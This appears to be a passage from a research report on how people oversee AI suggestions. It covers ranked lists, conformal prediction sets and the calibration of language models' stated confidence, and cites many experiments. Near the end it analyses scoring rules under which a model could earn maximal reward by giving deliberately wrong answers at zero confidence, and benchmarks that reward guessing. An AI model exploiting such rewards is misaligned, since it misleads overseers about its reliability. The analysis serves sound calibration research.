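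How often the list omits the right answer probably matters too. In a face-matching experiment, Baker and Bindemann (2025) found that people's decisions depended on how often the two photographs showed the same person. White and colleagues cite research in which people checking photo identification missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. An engineer whose AI nearly always lists the true cause of a fault might likewise become worse at noticing when the list leaves it out.

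### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the software's scores and shuffling its candidates, so that people judge each face on its own merits. Gibb and Riemen (2023) had proposed the same for fingerprints in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. Dror and Wertheim say that shuffling would be easy, but that researchers should first find out whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

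Their own results don't favour shuffling. In one experiment, shuffling raised examiners' odds of missing a true match by about 47%, and in another it had no clear effect. The increase may have occurred because true matches on the shuffled lists had lower scores on average. Shuffling doesn't solve missing answers either. White and colleagues had shuffled their lists, and most people still made the wrong decision about half the time.

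For an AI's list, shuffling would also remove useful information. Suppose the engineer with the broken server tests the three listed causes one at a time until one proves right. If their probabilities are 55%, 25% and 10%, working down the ranked list takes 1.65 tests on average, while testing in random order takes 2.1. Shuffling would have to prevent enough errors to justify the extra tests.

Hiding scores could also cause problems. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) tested people on single pairs of faces, with advice from highly accurate software. They were equally accurate whether they saw the software's similarity score or only its verdict, but with only the verdict they were more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs. An AI that hides its probabilities but still shows its preferred answer could have the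 same effect.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest a compromise in which the software reveals its scores only after the user has recorded a decision, and logs any later change. They did not test this. It would at least let an organisation see how often the scores change people's minds, but it would take more time, and people may stick to their first answer.

Another option is to let the list change as the user works. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that uses the programmer's feedback instead of one fixed ranking. In a test with 24 people and four faults, participants did significantly better with the tool than without it. That comparison does not show whether the tool works better than an ordinary ranked list.

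### Adding answers known to be wrong

A list could also include items the organisation knows are wrong, so that choosing one is clearly a mistake. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* with 347 American undergraduates, who each compared eight crime-scene fingerprints with a suspect's. Some students saw only the suspect's print, while others saw it alongside three prints from people known to be innocent, without knowing which was the suspect's. The researchers told students in the second group whenever they chose an innocent person's print.

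| Whose print was it? | Student's decision | Suspect's print alone | With three known wrong prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's | Matched the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| The suspect's | Matched a known wrong print | not possible | 40.8% |
| The suspect's | No match | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| Someone else's | Matched the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Someone else's | Matched a known wrong print | not possible | 60.1% |
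| Someone else's | No match | 64.3% | 26.7% |

The extra prints protected innocent suspects because most of the false matches fell on those prints, which the researchers knew to be wrong. Students were not more careful. When the suspect was innocent, they declared a false match in 73.3% of cases with the extra prints and 35.7% without them. Since half of the suspects were guilty, a match with the suspect was right about 74% of the time with the extra prints and 65% without them. But "no match" was right only about 56% of the time with the extra prints, compared with 67% without them.

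Rath and colleagues expected the feedback to reduce overconfidence, but students with the extra prints were more overconfident when they declared a match. A second experiment, with forensic science students, had a similar result. The two groups in the first experiment received slightly different instructions for rating their confidence, which may have affected the comparison. Adding false causes to an AI's list would probably have a similar drawback, because the engineer would have more wrong answers to reject in every real case.

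An organisation can avoid this drawback by adding whole test cases and leaving real ones unchanged. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into the lists that passport staff check at work. Dror and Wertheim did something similar when they mixed their lists into examiners' casework, and they found that examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches. Some test cases for an AI's lists should put the right answer low on the list and others should leave it out, because an overseer could do well on one kind and badly on the other. The specialist face examiners, for instance, were less likely than the other groups to choose a wrong face, but no less likely to say that the right face was missing when it was on the list.

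## Should the list grow when the model is less sure?

Most of the lists described so far had a fixed length, so an easy case came with as many alternatives as a hard one. A prediction set can hold one answer when the model is confident and many when it is not, so the overseer can see from its length how unsure the model is. The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the share of sets that miss the right answer near a chosen rate. People have labelled images and short texts more accurately with these sets than with fixed lists of three, most clearly when the set held only one label. But on some easy images they did worse with a set than with a single label and its probability. The participants in these experiments were recruited online and were not specialists.

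### How conformal prediction chooses the length

Conformal prediction needs a model that gives a probability to every possible answer. It also needs calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%.
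2. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the model gave it 95%, the score is 0.05. If the model gave it 10%, the score is 0.90.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and list those that score no higher than the cut-off.

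Suppose a company has 19 past server failures with known causes and accepts a 10% error rate. The cut-off is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.80, the list for a new failure includes every cause with a probability of at least 20%. The list has one cause when the model gives three causes probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and two when it gives four causes 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%.

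If the new failure comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the true cause is on the list.

This works even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. An overconfident model will give the right answer a very low probability in some calibration cases, which raises the cut-off and lengthens the lists. But a model whose probabilities contain little information has to list almost everything to include the right answer 90% of the time. Choosing a lower error rate also lengthens the lists, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that demanding 100% certainty produces a useless list of every possible answer. With only 19 calibration cases, an error rate of 1% would also produce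 that list, because the formula would set the cut-off at the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist.

This simple score can also produce an empty list when the model is least sure. If the model gives ten causes 10% each, none reaches 20%. Other versions add up the probabilities from the most likely answer downwards, so the length of the list follows the difficulty of the case more closely. The two experiments below that compared sets with fixed lists used such a version, with a penalty for long lists.

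### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% target is an average over many cases. Suppose 80 of 100 server failures are easy, and the list contains the true cause in 78 of them. The other 20 are hard, and the list contains the true cause in only 12. The lists meet the 90% target but omit the true cause in 8 of the 20 hard failures.

The guarantee describes the method's lists on average, but it is easy to misread as a statement about the list at hand. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* interprets an example 95% set with two diseases as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them, a reading that Hullman and colleagues warn against. In the server example, if the model's probabilities are calibrated, the list with two causes has an 80% chance (45% + 35%) of containing the true one, although the method's coverage is 90%.

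The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases the company might have collected. With a set of 19 cases, actual coverage could easily be six or seven points above or below 90%. With 1,000, it would usually be within a point or two. New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. If the company buys servers that fail in new ways, the old cut-off no longer guarantees 90% coverage.

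Coverage can also be poor for particular kinds of case. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who picks the right label whenever it is on the list. This expert's accuracy on each kind of case equals the coverage for that kind, so if the lists usually leave out a rare fault, the expert usually misses it. An adjusted method improved accuracy on the kinds with the worst results and slightly reduced it on the kinds with the best.

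A long list is a sign that the case is hard, but not that the right answer is missing. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, built 95% prediction sets for 25,000 photographs. The right label was missing from 3.9% of the sets with at most one label and from 2.6% of the sets with more than 100. Because most sets were very short, more than half of all omissions were in sets with at most one label. Such a set, like an ordinary single answer, gives an overseer no alternatives to consider. Its stated error rate is also 5% in every case, whereas a residual varies from case to case.

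### Sets compared with lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with three tasks. People named an object in a photograph they saw for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set.

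The researchers designed the two kinds of list to have equal coverage and told participants what that coverage was. They did not show the model's ranking or its probabilities. Participants could choose any label, whether or not it was on the list.

| Task | Coverage of lists of three | Coverage of sets | Average labels per set | Model's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 83.3% |
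| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 67.2% |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 91.1% |

People were more accurate with sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Neither format consistently made people faster.

The sets helped most when they held one label. In those cases, people with a fixed list still had two wrong labels to rule out. With longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer of the sets had only one label.

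If much of the benefit comes from sets with one label, a single answer might have worked as well every time. The experiment didn't test this, because no group saw only the model's top label. On emotions, that label was right 67.2% of the time, so people who copied it would have done eight points better than those who saw sets. An earlier test by Babbar and colleagues compared sets with single labels, but it had only 15 people per group. Cresswell's team also criticise it for using hand-picked images, some of which highlighted errors in the single label.

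Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying a list's length helps people judge when to trust it. People given sets of varying length chose a listed label 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. People given lists of three chose a listed label slightly more often than the coverage justified on the object and emotion tasks. But these rates do not show whether people chose an unlisted label when the correct one was missing from the list.

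On objects the model was poor at recognising, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people who had no help.

### Easy, hard and corrupted photographs

Zhang's team did include a single answer in their experiment. They recruited 600 Americans online and asked each to label 16 photographs, using 1,000 possible labels and a search tool. One group had no advice. The others saw one of three displays:

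- the model's top label with its probability;
- the model's top ten labels with their probabilities;
- a 95% conformal set, ordered from most to least likely but without probabilities.

The researchers corrupted 12 of each person's 16 photographs with effects such as blur, snow or frost, so that they no longer resembled the calibration cases. They also balanced the photographs by whether they were easy or hard for the model and whether their sets were shorter or longer. The table gives participants' accuracy as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

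| Photographs | Average labels per set | One label | Ten labels | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, corrupted | 5 (shorter) or 28 (longer) | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, uncorrupted, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard, corrupted, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, corrupted, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For the easy corrupted photographs, all three displays always contained the right label, so extra labels could only make the choice harder. Yet people did worse with the sets than with the ten labels, even though half of the sets averaged only five labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities helped people pick the right label from the ten. If so, a list's length is a poor substitute for probabilities. On easy photographs without corruption, people also tended to do better with one label or ten than with a set.

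For the hard corrupted photographs, the sets did best largely because they were long enough to include the right label. They included it for 18 of the 20 photographs, compared with eight for the ten-label lists and one for the single label.

Wrong advice made people less accurate on the hard corrupted photographs. Without advice, they were right 23.6% of the time on the photographs with shorter sets and 52.2% of the time on those with longer sets. A single label lowered these figures by about 7 and 11 points. On the photographs with longer sets, the ten labels lowered accuracy by 22 points, because they omitted the right label for eight of the ten photographs. The sets omitted it for only one, but people did no better with a set of about 91 labels than with no advice. The researchers suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases.

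Participants also missed right answers that were shown to them. Zhang's team reports that, on uncorrupted photographs, the right label was shown for 60% of the wrong answers given with sets and 80% of those given with ten labels. The figure for sets may be too low. It implies that 40% of the errors came from photographs whose sets lacked the right label, but only two of the 40 uncorrupted photographs had such sets, and those two could explain little more than a quarter of the errors.

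People seem to have been more willing to search for themselves when they were shown a single label. On uncorrupted photographs, 39% of people with one label took all their answers from the display, compared with 95% of those with ten labels and 90% of those with sets. On corrupted photographs, the figures were 3%, 25% and 48%. This pattern fits the concern that an overseer with a list will stop looking beyond it, although choosing from a list is sensible when it nearly always contains the answer, and a longer list gives people less reason to look elsewhere.

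Across all the photographs, people were right 41% of the time without advice, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. The sets' small lead depends on the mix of photographs, three-quarters of which were corrupted and half of which were hard. An organisation whose cases are mostly easy might do better with a single label. As with the radiologists' ratings, asking users would not have shown which display helped most, because all three groups were willing to pay about the same to use theirs again ($1.70 to $1.84).

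### Confining people to the list

If people are bad at judging when to choose an answer outside a list, a system could restrict them to the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories such as "dog" and "truck". In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the list. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then choose any label. Both versions let them choose any label if the list was empty.

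People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the image classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. At every error rate that gave competitive results, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set (the strict version) than when they could also choose a label outside it (the lenient version). With the lenient version, people found a right label outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right label was in it. This comparison overstates the harm from letting people choose outside the set, because it also counts wrong labels picked from the set, which people could have picked in the strict version too.

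A longer list contains the right answer more often but makes it harder to pick out. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore look for the error rate at which people are most accurate instead of fixing one in advance. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it, so one person's answer shows what would have happened with many other cut-offs. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible cut-offs, and about seven answers can provide information about all of them. The assumption is untestable, but a weaker version held in the data. On all but the easiest images, people were more accurate on average with shorter lists that contained the right label.

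An overseer confined to the list is always wrong when the right answer is missing from it, so u in the earlier calculation is zero. If the right answer is missing from 20% of lists, even a perfect overseer can't be right more than 80% of the time.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) measure part of this downside by counting a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under the assumption about shorter lists, this happens exactly when the person alone would have been right and the set omits the right label. An organisation can therefore estimate the harm before using the system, from the answers people give without help. If the sets omit the right label in 10 of 100 cases and people alone would have been right in six of those 10, the harm is 6%.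 The system could still raise average accuracy by helping people with the other 90.

In tests on the same kind of distorted photographs, restricting people's choices caused some harm at every level of restriction. When the researchers set a limit of 1% on this harm, the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded it. Straitouri and colleagues treat all errors as equally bad, although one wrong diagnosis might do far more damage than another.

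Confining people to the list could also remove dissent from a group. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use previously collected human answers to simulate a system that chooses whose answers to combine. The system drops anyone whose initial answer is not in the conformal set. This improved accuracy over simpler ways of choosing experts, but when the set omits the right answer, the system drops everyone who initially gave it.

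Given these results, confining people to the list is a reasonable way to raise average accuracy when the set of labels is fixed and the model is good. But it is a poor form of oversight, because people can't correct the model when the whole list is wrong. It also makes little sense for the engineer with the broken server, who may find a cause that nobody thought to include among the labels.

### Is coverage the right target?

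Hullman's team argue that decision-makers need something other than coverage. To choose well, a person needs to know how likely each answer is and how serious each mistake would be, and a conformal set provides neither. With the 20% cut-off from the server example, probabilities of 75%, 22% and 3% produce a list of two, and so do probabilities of 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%. An engineer who sees only the two names can't tell whether one is much more likely than the other.

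The cut-off also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. A 20% cut-off would drop the failing disk (10%) from the AI's list in the opening example, even though a failing disk puts the data at risk.

Without probabilities, people have to invent a way to use the set, and Hullman and colleagues describe several:

- **Treating the items as equally likely.** Someone who sees two causes gives each 50% and ignores everything else.
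- **Checking a prior view against the set.** Suppose an engineer starts with 50% for a memory leak, 33% for a cache fault and 17% for a failing disk. A 95% set then names only the cache and the disk. The engineer might divide 95% between those two in their original proportions, giving the cache 63% and the disk 32%, and leave 5% for the leak. This wrongly assumes that the 95% applies to this particular list.
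- **Preparing for the worst case on the list.** An engineer who sees "cache fault, failing disk" backs up the data first. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this strategy is optimal for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst outcome. For someone who wants the best result on average, they find no single best way to use a set.

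Overseers may also know things the model does not. If the engineer knows that a colleague changed the cache settings that morning, the engineer should no longer take the list's 90% coverage as the chance that it contains the cause of this failure. The same is true of a calibrated probability, so this objection doesn't favour either format.

There are still reasons to use sets. Reliable probabilities for many possible answers can require more data than is practical, while conformal prediction works with any model and is simple to apply. A set's length can be informative even when the guarantee fails, and seeing several possibilities might make people think more broadly. But Hullman and colleagues point out that the measured differences between sets and other lists have been small, about four percentage points even on the corrupted photographs where sets had the largest advantage.

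They suggest starting from what people need, such as good decisions or short lists, and then making coverage as high as those needs allow. Some evidence supports departing from the standard method. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites an algorithm that builds sets differently and made people more accurate than standard conformal sets did.

An AI could also vary the length of the list and give a probability for each item, grouping everything below the cut-off as "something else". The engineer would see "memory leak, 90%; something else, 10%" for an easy failure and "memory leak, 45%; cache misconfiguration, 35%; something else, 20%" for a hard one. The list could still include dangerous causes that fall below the cut-off. This format would need calibrated probabilities, which conformal prediction does not supply. Neither Cresswell's team nor Zhang's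 tested the format.

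## Can overseers rely on the probabilities a language model states?

A list such as "memory leak, 45%; cache misconfiguration, 35%; something else, 20%" helps an engineer only if the figures are roughly right. In 2023, leading language models gave most of their answers a confidence of 80% or more, whether or not they were right. Some newer models do much better, and training that penalises misplaced confidence can improve calibration a lot. But a model well calibrated on one kind of question may be badly calibrated on another, and even calibrated probabilities often separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. People who recognise that an answer is doubtful may also have no better one.

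### Three ways to get a probability

Researchers mainly use three methods:

- **Token probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can read off the probability of the tokens in its answer. They can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and read off the probability of "yes".
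- **Agreement among samples.** Researchers ask the same question several times and count matching answers. If seven of ten replies blame a memory leak, the probability is 70%.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number as part of its answer, as in "memory leak, 70%".

Token probability measures how likely the model is to write particular words. It can be low for a right answer that has many possible wordings, and high for a fluent false statement, such as "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Agreement between repeated answers measures consistency, so a model with a fixed misconception can give the same wrong answer ten times and score 100%. Stated confidence is more generated text, and may imitate how people write about confidence. But it is the easiest of the three to obtain, because token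 probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models and repeated sampling costs more.

The methods can even rank different answers first. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions and collected ten candidate answers to each. On only 592 of the questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be correct.

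A model can have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right. This signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the stated number (a similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean identical). Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal improved calibration substantially.

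### Two tests of a probability

Calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from how often its answers are correct. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.10 usually means the probabilities are off by about ten percentage points on average.

AUROC measures how well a model's stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation.

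An overseer looking for errors needs a high AUROC, which a low calibration error does not guarantee. In one of Xiong's tests, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but the stated confidence could not help anyone find the wrong answers.

### Does asking for several guesses help?

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked language models for several guesses and a probability for each, then took the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. They drew on the "consider the opposite" experiments by Lord and colleagues. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error on three sets of questions.

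| Source of the probability | Trivia | School science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement on all three sets. Asking for four guesses reduced calibration error further on science and misconceptions, but not on trivia. It barely changed how well GPT-4's confidence ranked its answers, with a slight improvement on trivia and slight declines on the other two sets.

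A likely explanation is that a model has less probability left for its first guess when it divides 100% among four. Lower probabilities correct an overconfident model, but GPT-4 was already well calibrated on trivia. Lowering every first answer's probability by a similar amount also doesn't help an overseer tell which first answers are wrong.

Xiong's team compared five ways of prompting and found that asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. When they simply asked GPT-4 how confident it was, its average AUROC was 0.63. Agreement among sampled answers was often more informative than stated confidence. With five samples, GPT-3.5's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on maths problems, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law.

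### Measurements on newer models

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations, and others asked for a particular word in a famous book. The rest were about things a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

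Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score does not prove that a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. It would have scored worse, at 0.143, if it had stated 82.7% for every answer, so its probabilities carried some information about individual answers. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for stating 70.5% every time. By this measure, the volunteer's probabilities were more informative than Gemini's.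 One reason may be that the leading models stated about 25% on the unknowable questions but guessed right much more often than that.

The probabilities that small models state can be far less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when someone simply asks for a percentage.

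### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin noticed that a model that knows little about a subject may accept whatever claim it is given. It might put 60% on an actor's having been born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% on 1990. Their method uses this contradiction to detect overconfidence:

1. The model answers the question and generates rival answers.
2. In separate conversations, it gives its confidence in each one.
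3. If the total exceeds 100%, the researchers divide the confidence in the main answer by the total.
4. They average the result with the agreement among several samples.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI about three possible causes of a failure separately, and it gives 90% to a memory leak, 80% to a cache fault and 30% to a failing disk. These add up to 200%, so the third step reduces the probability of a memory leak to 45%. The full method also gives less weight to alternatives that mean the same thing or do not contradict the main answer.

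The researchers tested the method on up to 1,000 difficult factual questions:

| Source of the probability | GPT-4.1: calibration error | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: calibration error | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when asked if its answer is correct | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Several guesses with stated confidence, in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
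| Agreement among samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Comparison with rivals, using stated confidence | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Comparison with rivals, using token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

The second row is the closest to a ranked list, and its probabilities were poor for both models. A model that writes all its guesses in one reply can make their probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, so that total is no evidence that the probabilities are right. An engineer could test a list by asking for the probability of each cause in a new conversation and checking whether the total stays near 100%.

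Comparing an answer with rival answers greatly improved calibration, but the version that used only stated confidence was no better than simpler methods at separating GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones. Access to token probabilities made a large difference, so an organisation that buys a model without that access may have to rely on repeated sampling to find errors.

### What moderate separation costs an overseer

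Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that AUROC is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers too. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

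An overseer could check the doubtful answers instead of discarding them. In a batch of 100, the simulated model gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. To let only five errors through, the overseer can accept the 41 most confident answers without checking them and must check the other 59, of which 39 are right.

### When calibration does not carry over

A model's probabilities, like the cut-offs in conformal prediction, can become unreliable when the cases change. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this with Jev and Laya, two AI systems that take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Software can use such a system to make confident decisions automatically and send the rest to a person.

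The researchers used English examples to choose a probability cut-off above which 95% of Jev's decisions should be right. When they applied it to 51 other combinations of language and region, accuracy above the cut-off reached 95% in only eight. Ordinary typing errors also made cut-offs chosen on clean text unreliable, and a single typo could reverse a decision whose stated probability was 0.9999.

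Even without such changes, Brom and Weigang found that picking the cut-off that looked right on a set of examples failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter statistical method, which allows for the limited number of examples, delivered it in all 190. An organisation that wants to skip human checks above a certain probability should therefore leave a margin for error and test the cut-off on its own cases.

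### Training that rewards guessing

One cause of overconfidence is the way developers grade their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The paper examines ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know".

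One proposal is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and declining to answer scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, because at exactly 90% the average score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This teaches a model when to answer, but an overseer who receives an answer would still not know whether it was 91% or 99% likely to be right.

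### Training for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a useful number. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, examines its own uncertainty and states a confidence. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

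| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 | 0 − 0.3² = −0.09 |

Exaggeration lowers the average reward, which is highest when the model states the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 90% receives 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27 on average, while a model that states 30% receives 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09.

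When a model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its average reward is p², which is 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% gets a reward of zero, even though the stated probability is perfectly accurate.

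This depends on both parts of the reward. If the model received only the penalty for inaccurate confidence, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would score zero, the maximum, while an honest answer at 70% would average −0.21. Some other scoring rules can favour deliberately wrong answers even when right answers get a point. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, an honest answer at 50% would average about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would still score zero.

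Damani's team trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always be sure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, maths and science.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
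|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model rewarded only for right answers stated confidence levels that separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. On questions similar to the training questions, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward, because telling the conventionally trained model to examine its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34.

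On the other questions, RLCR's probabilities were still off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. An AI trained this way on web server failures might therefore give unreliable probabilities for database failures. The model was small, so the results may differ for the largest models. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to several answers at once.

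### What people take from a model's answer

Most users never see a probability and have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 Americans can do this. Each person read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

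| Model | AUROC of the model's token probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These figures are for the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which answers were wrong than readers could get from the text. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

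The researchers also had the models begin some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence changed accordingly. They then analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, to simulate a model whose wording always did. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

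Matching the wording to the model's probability improved people's estimates but did not make their decisions more accurate. In the experiments with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, participants saw the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and also chose answers themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they had little basis for choosing a better answer when they doubted the model. An expert given the same warning might be able to find the right answer.

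### Do people use the numbers?

An experiment on displayed probabilities should measure both whether people trust the right answers and whether they make better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) treats these as separate outcomes, and Steyvers's results show how one can improve without the other.

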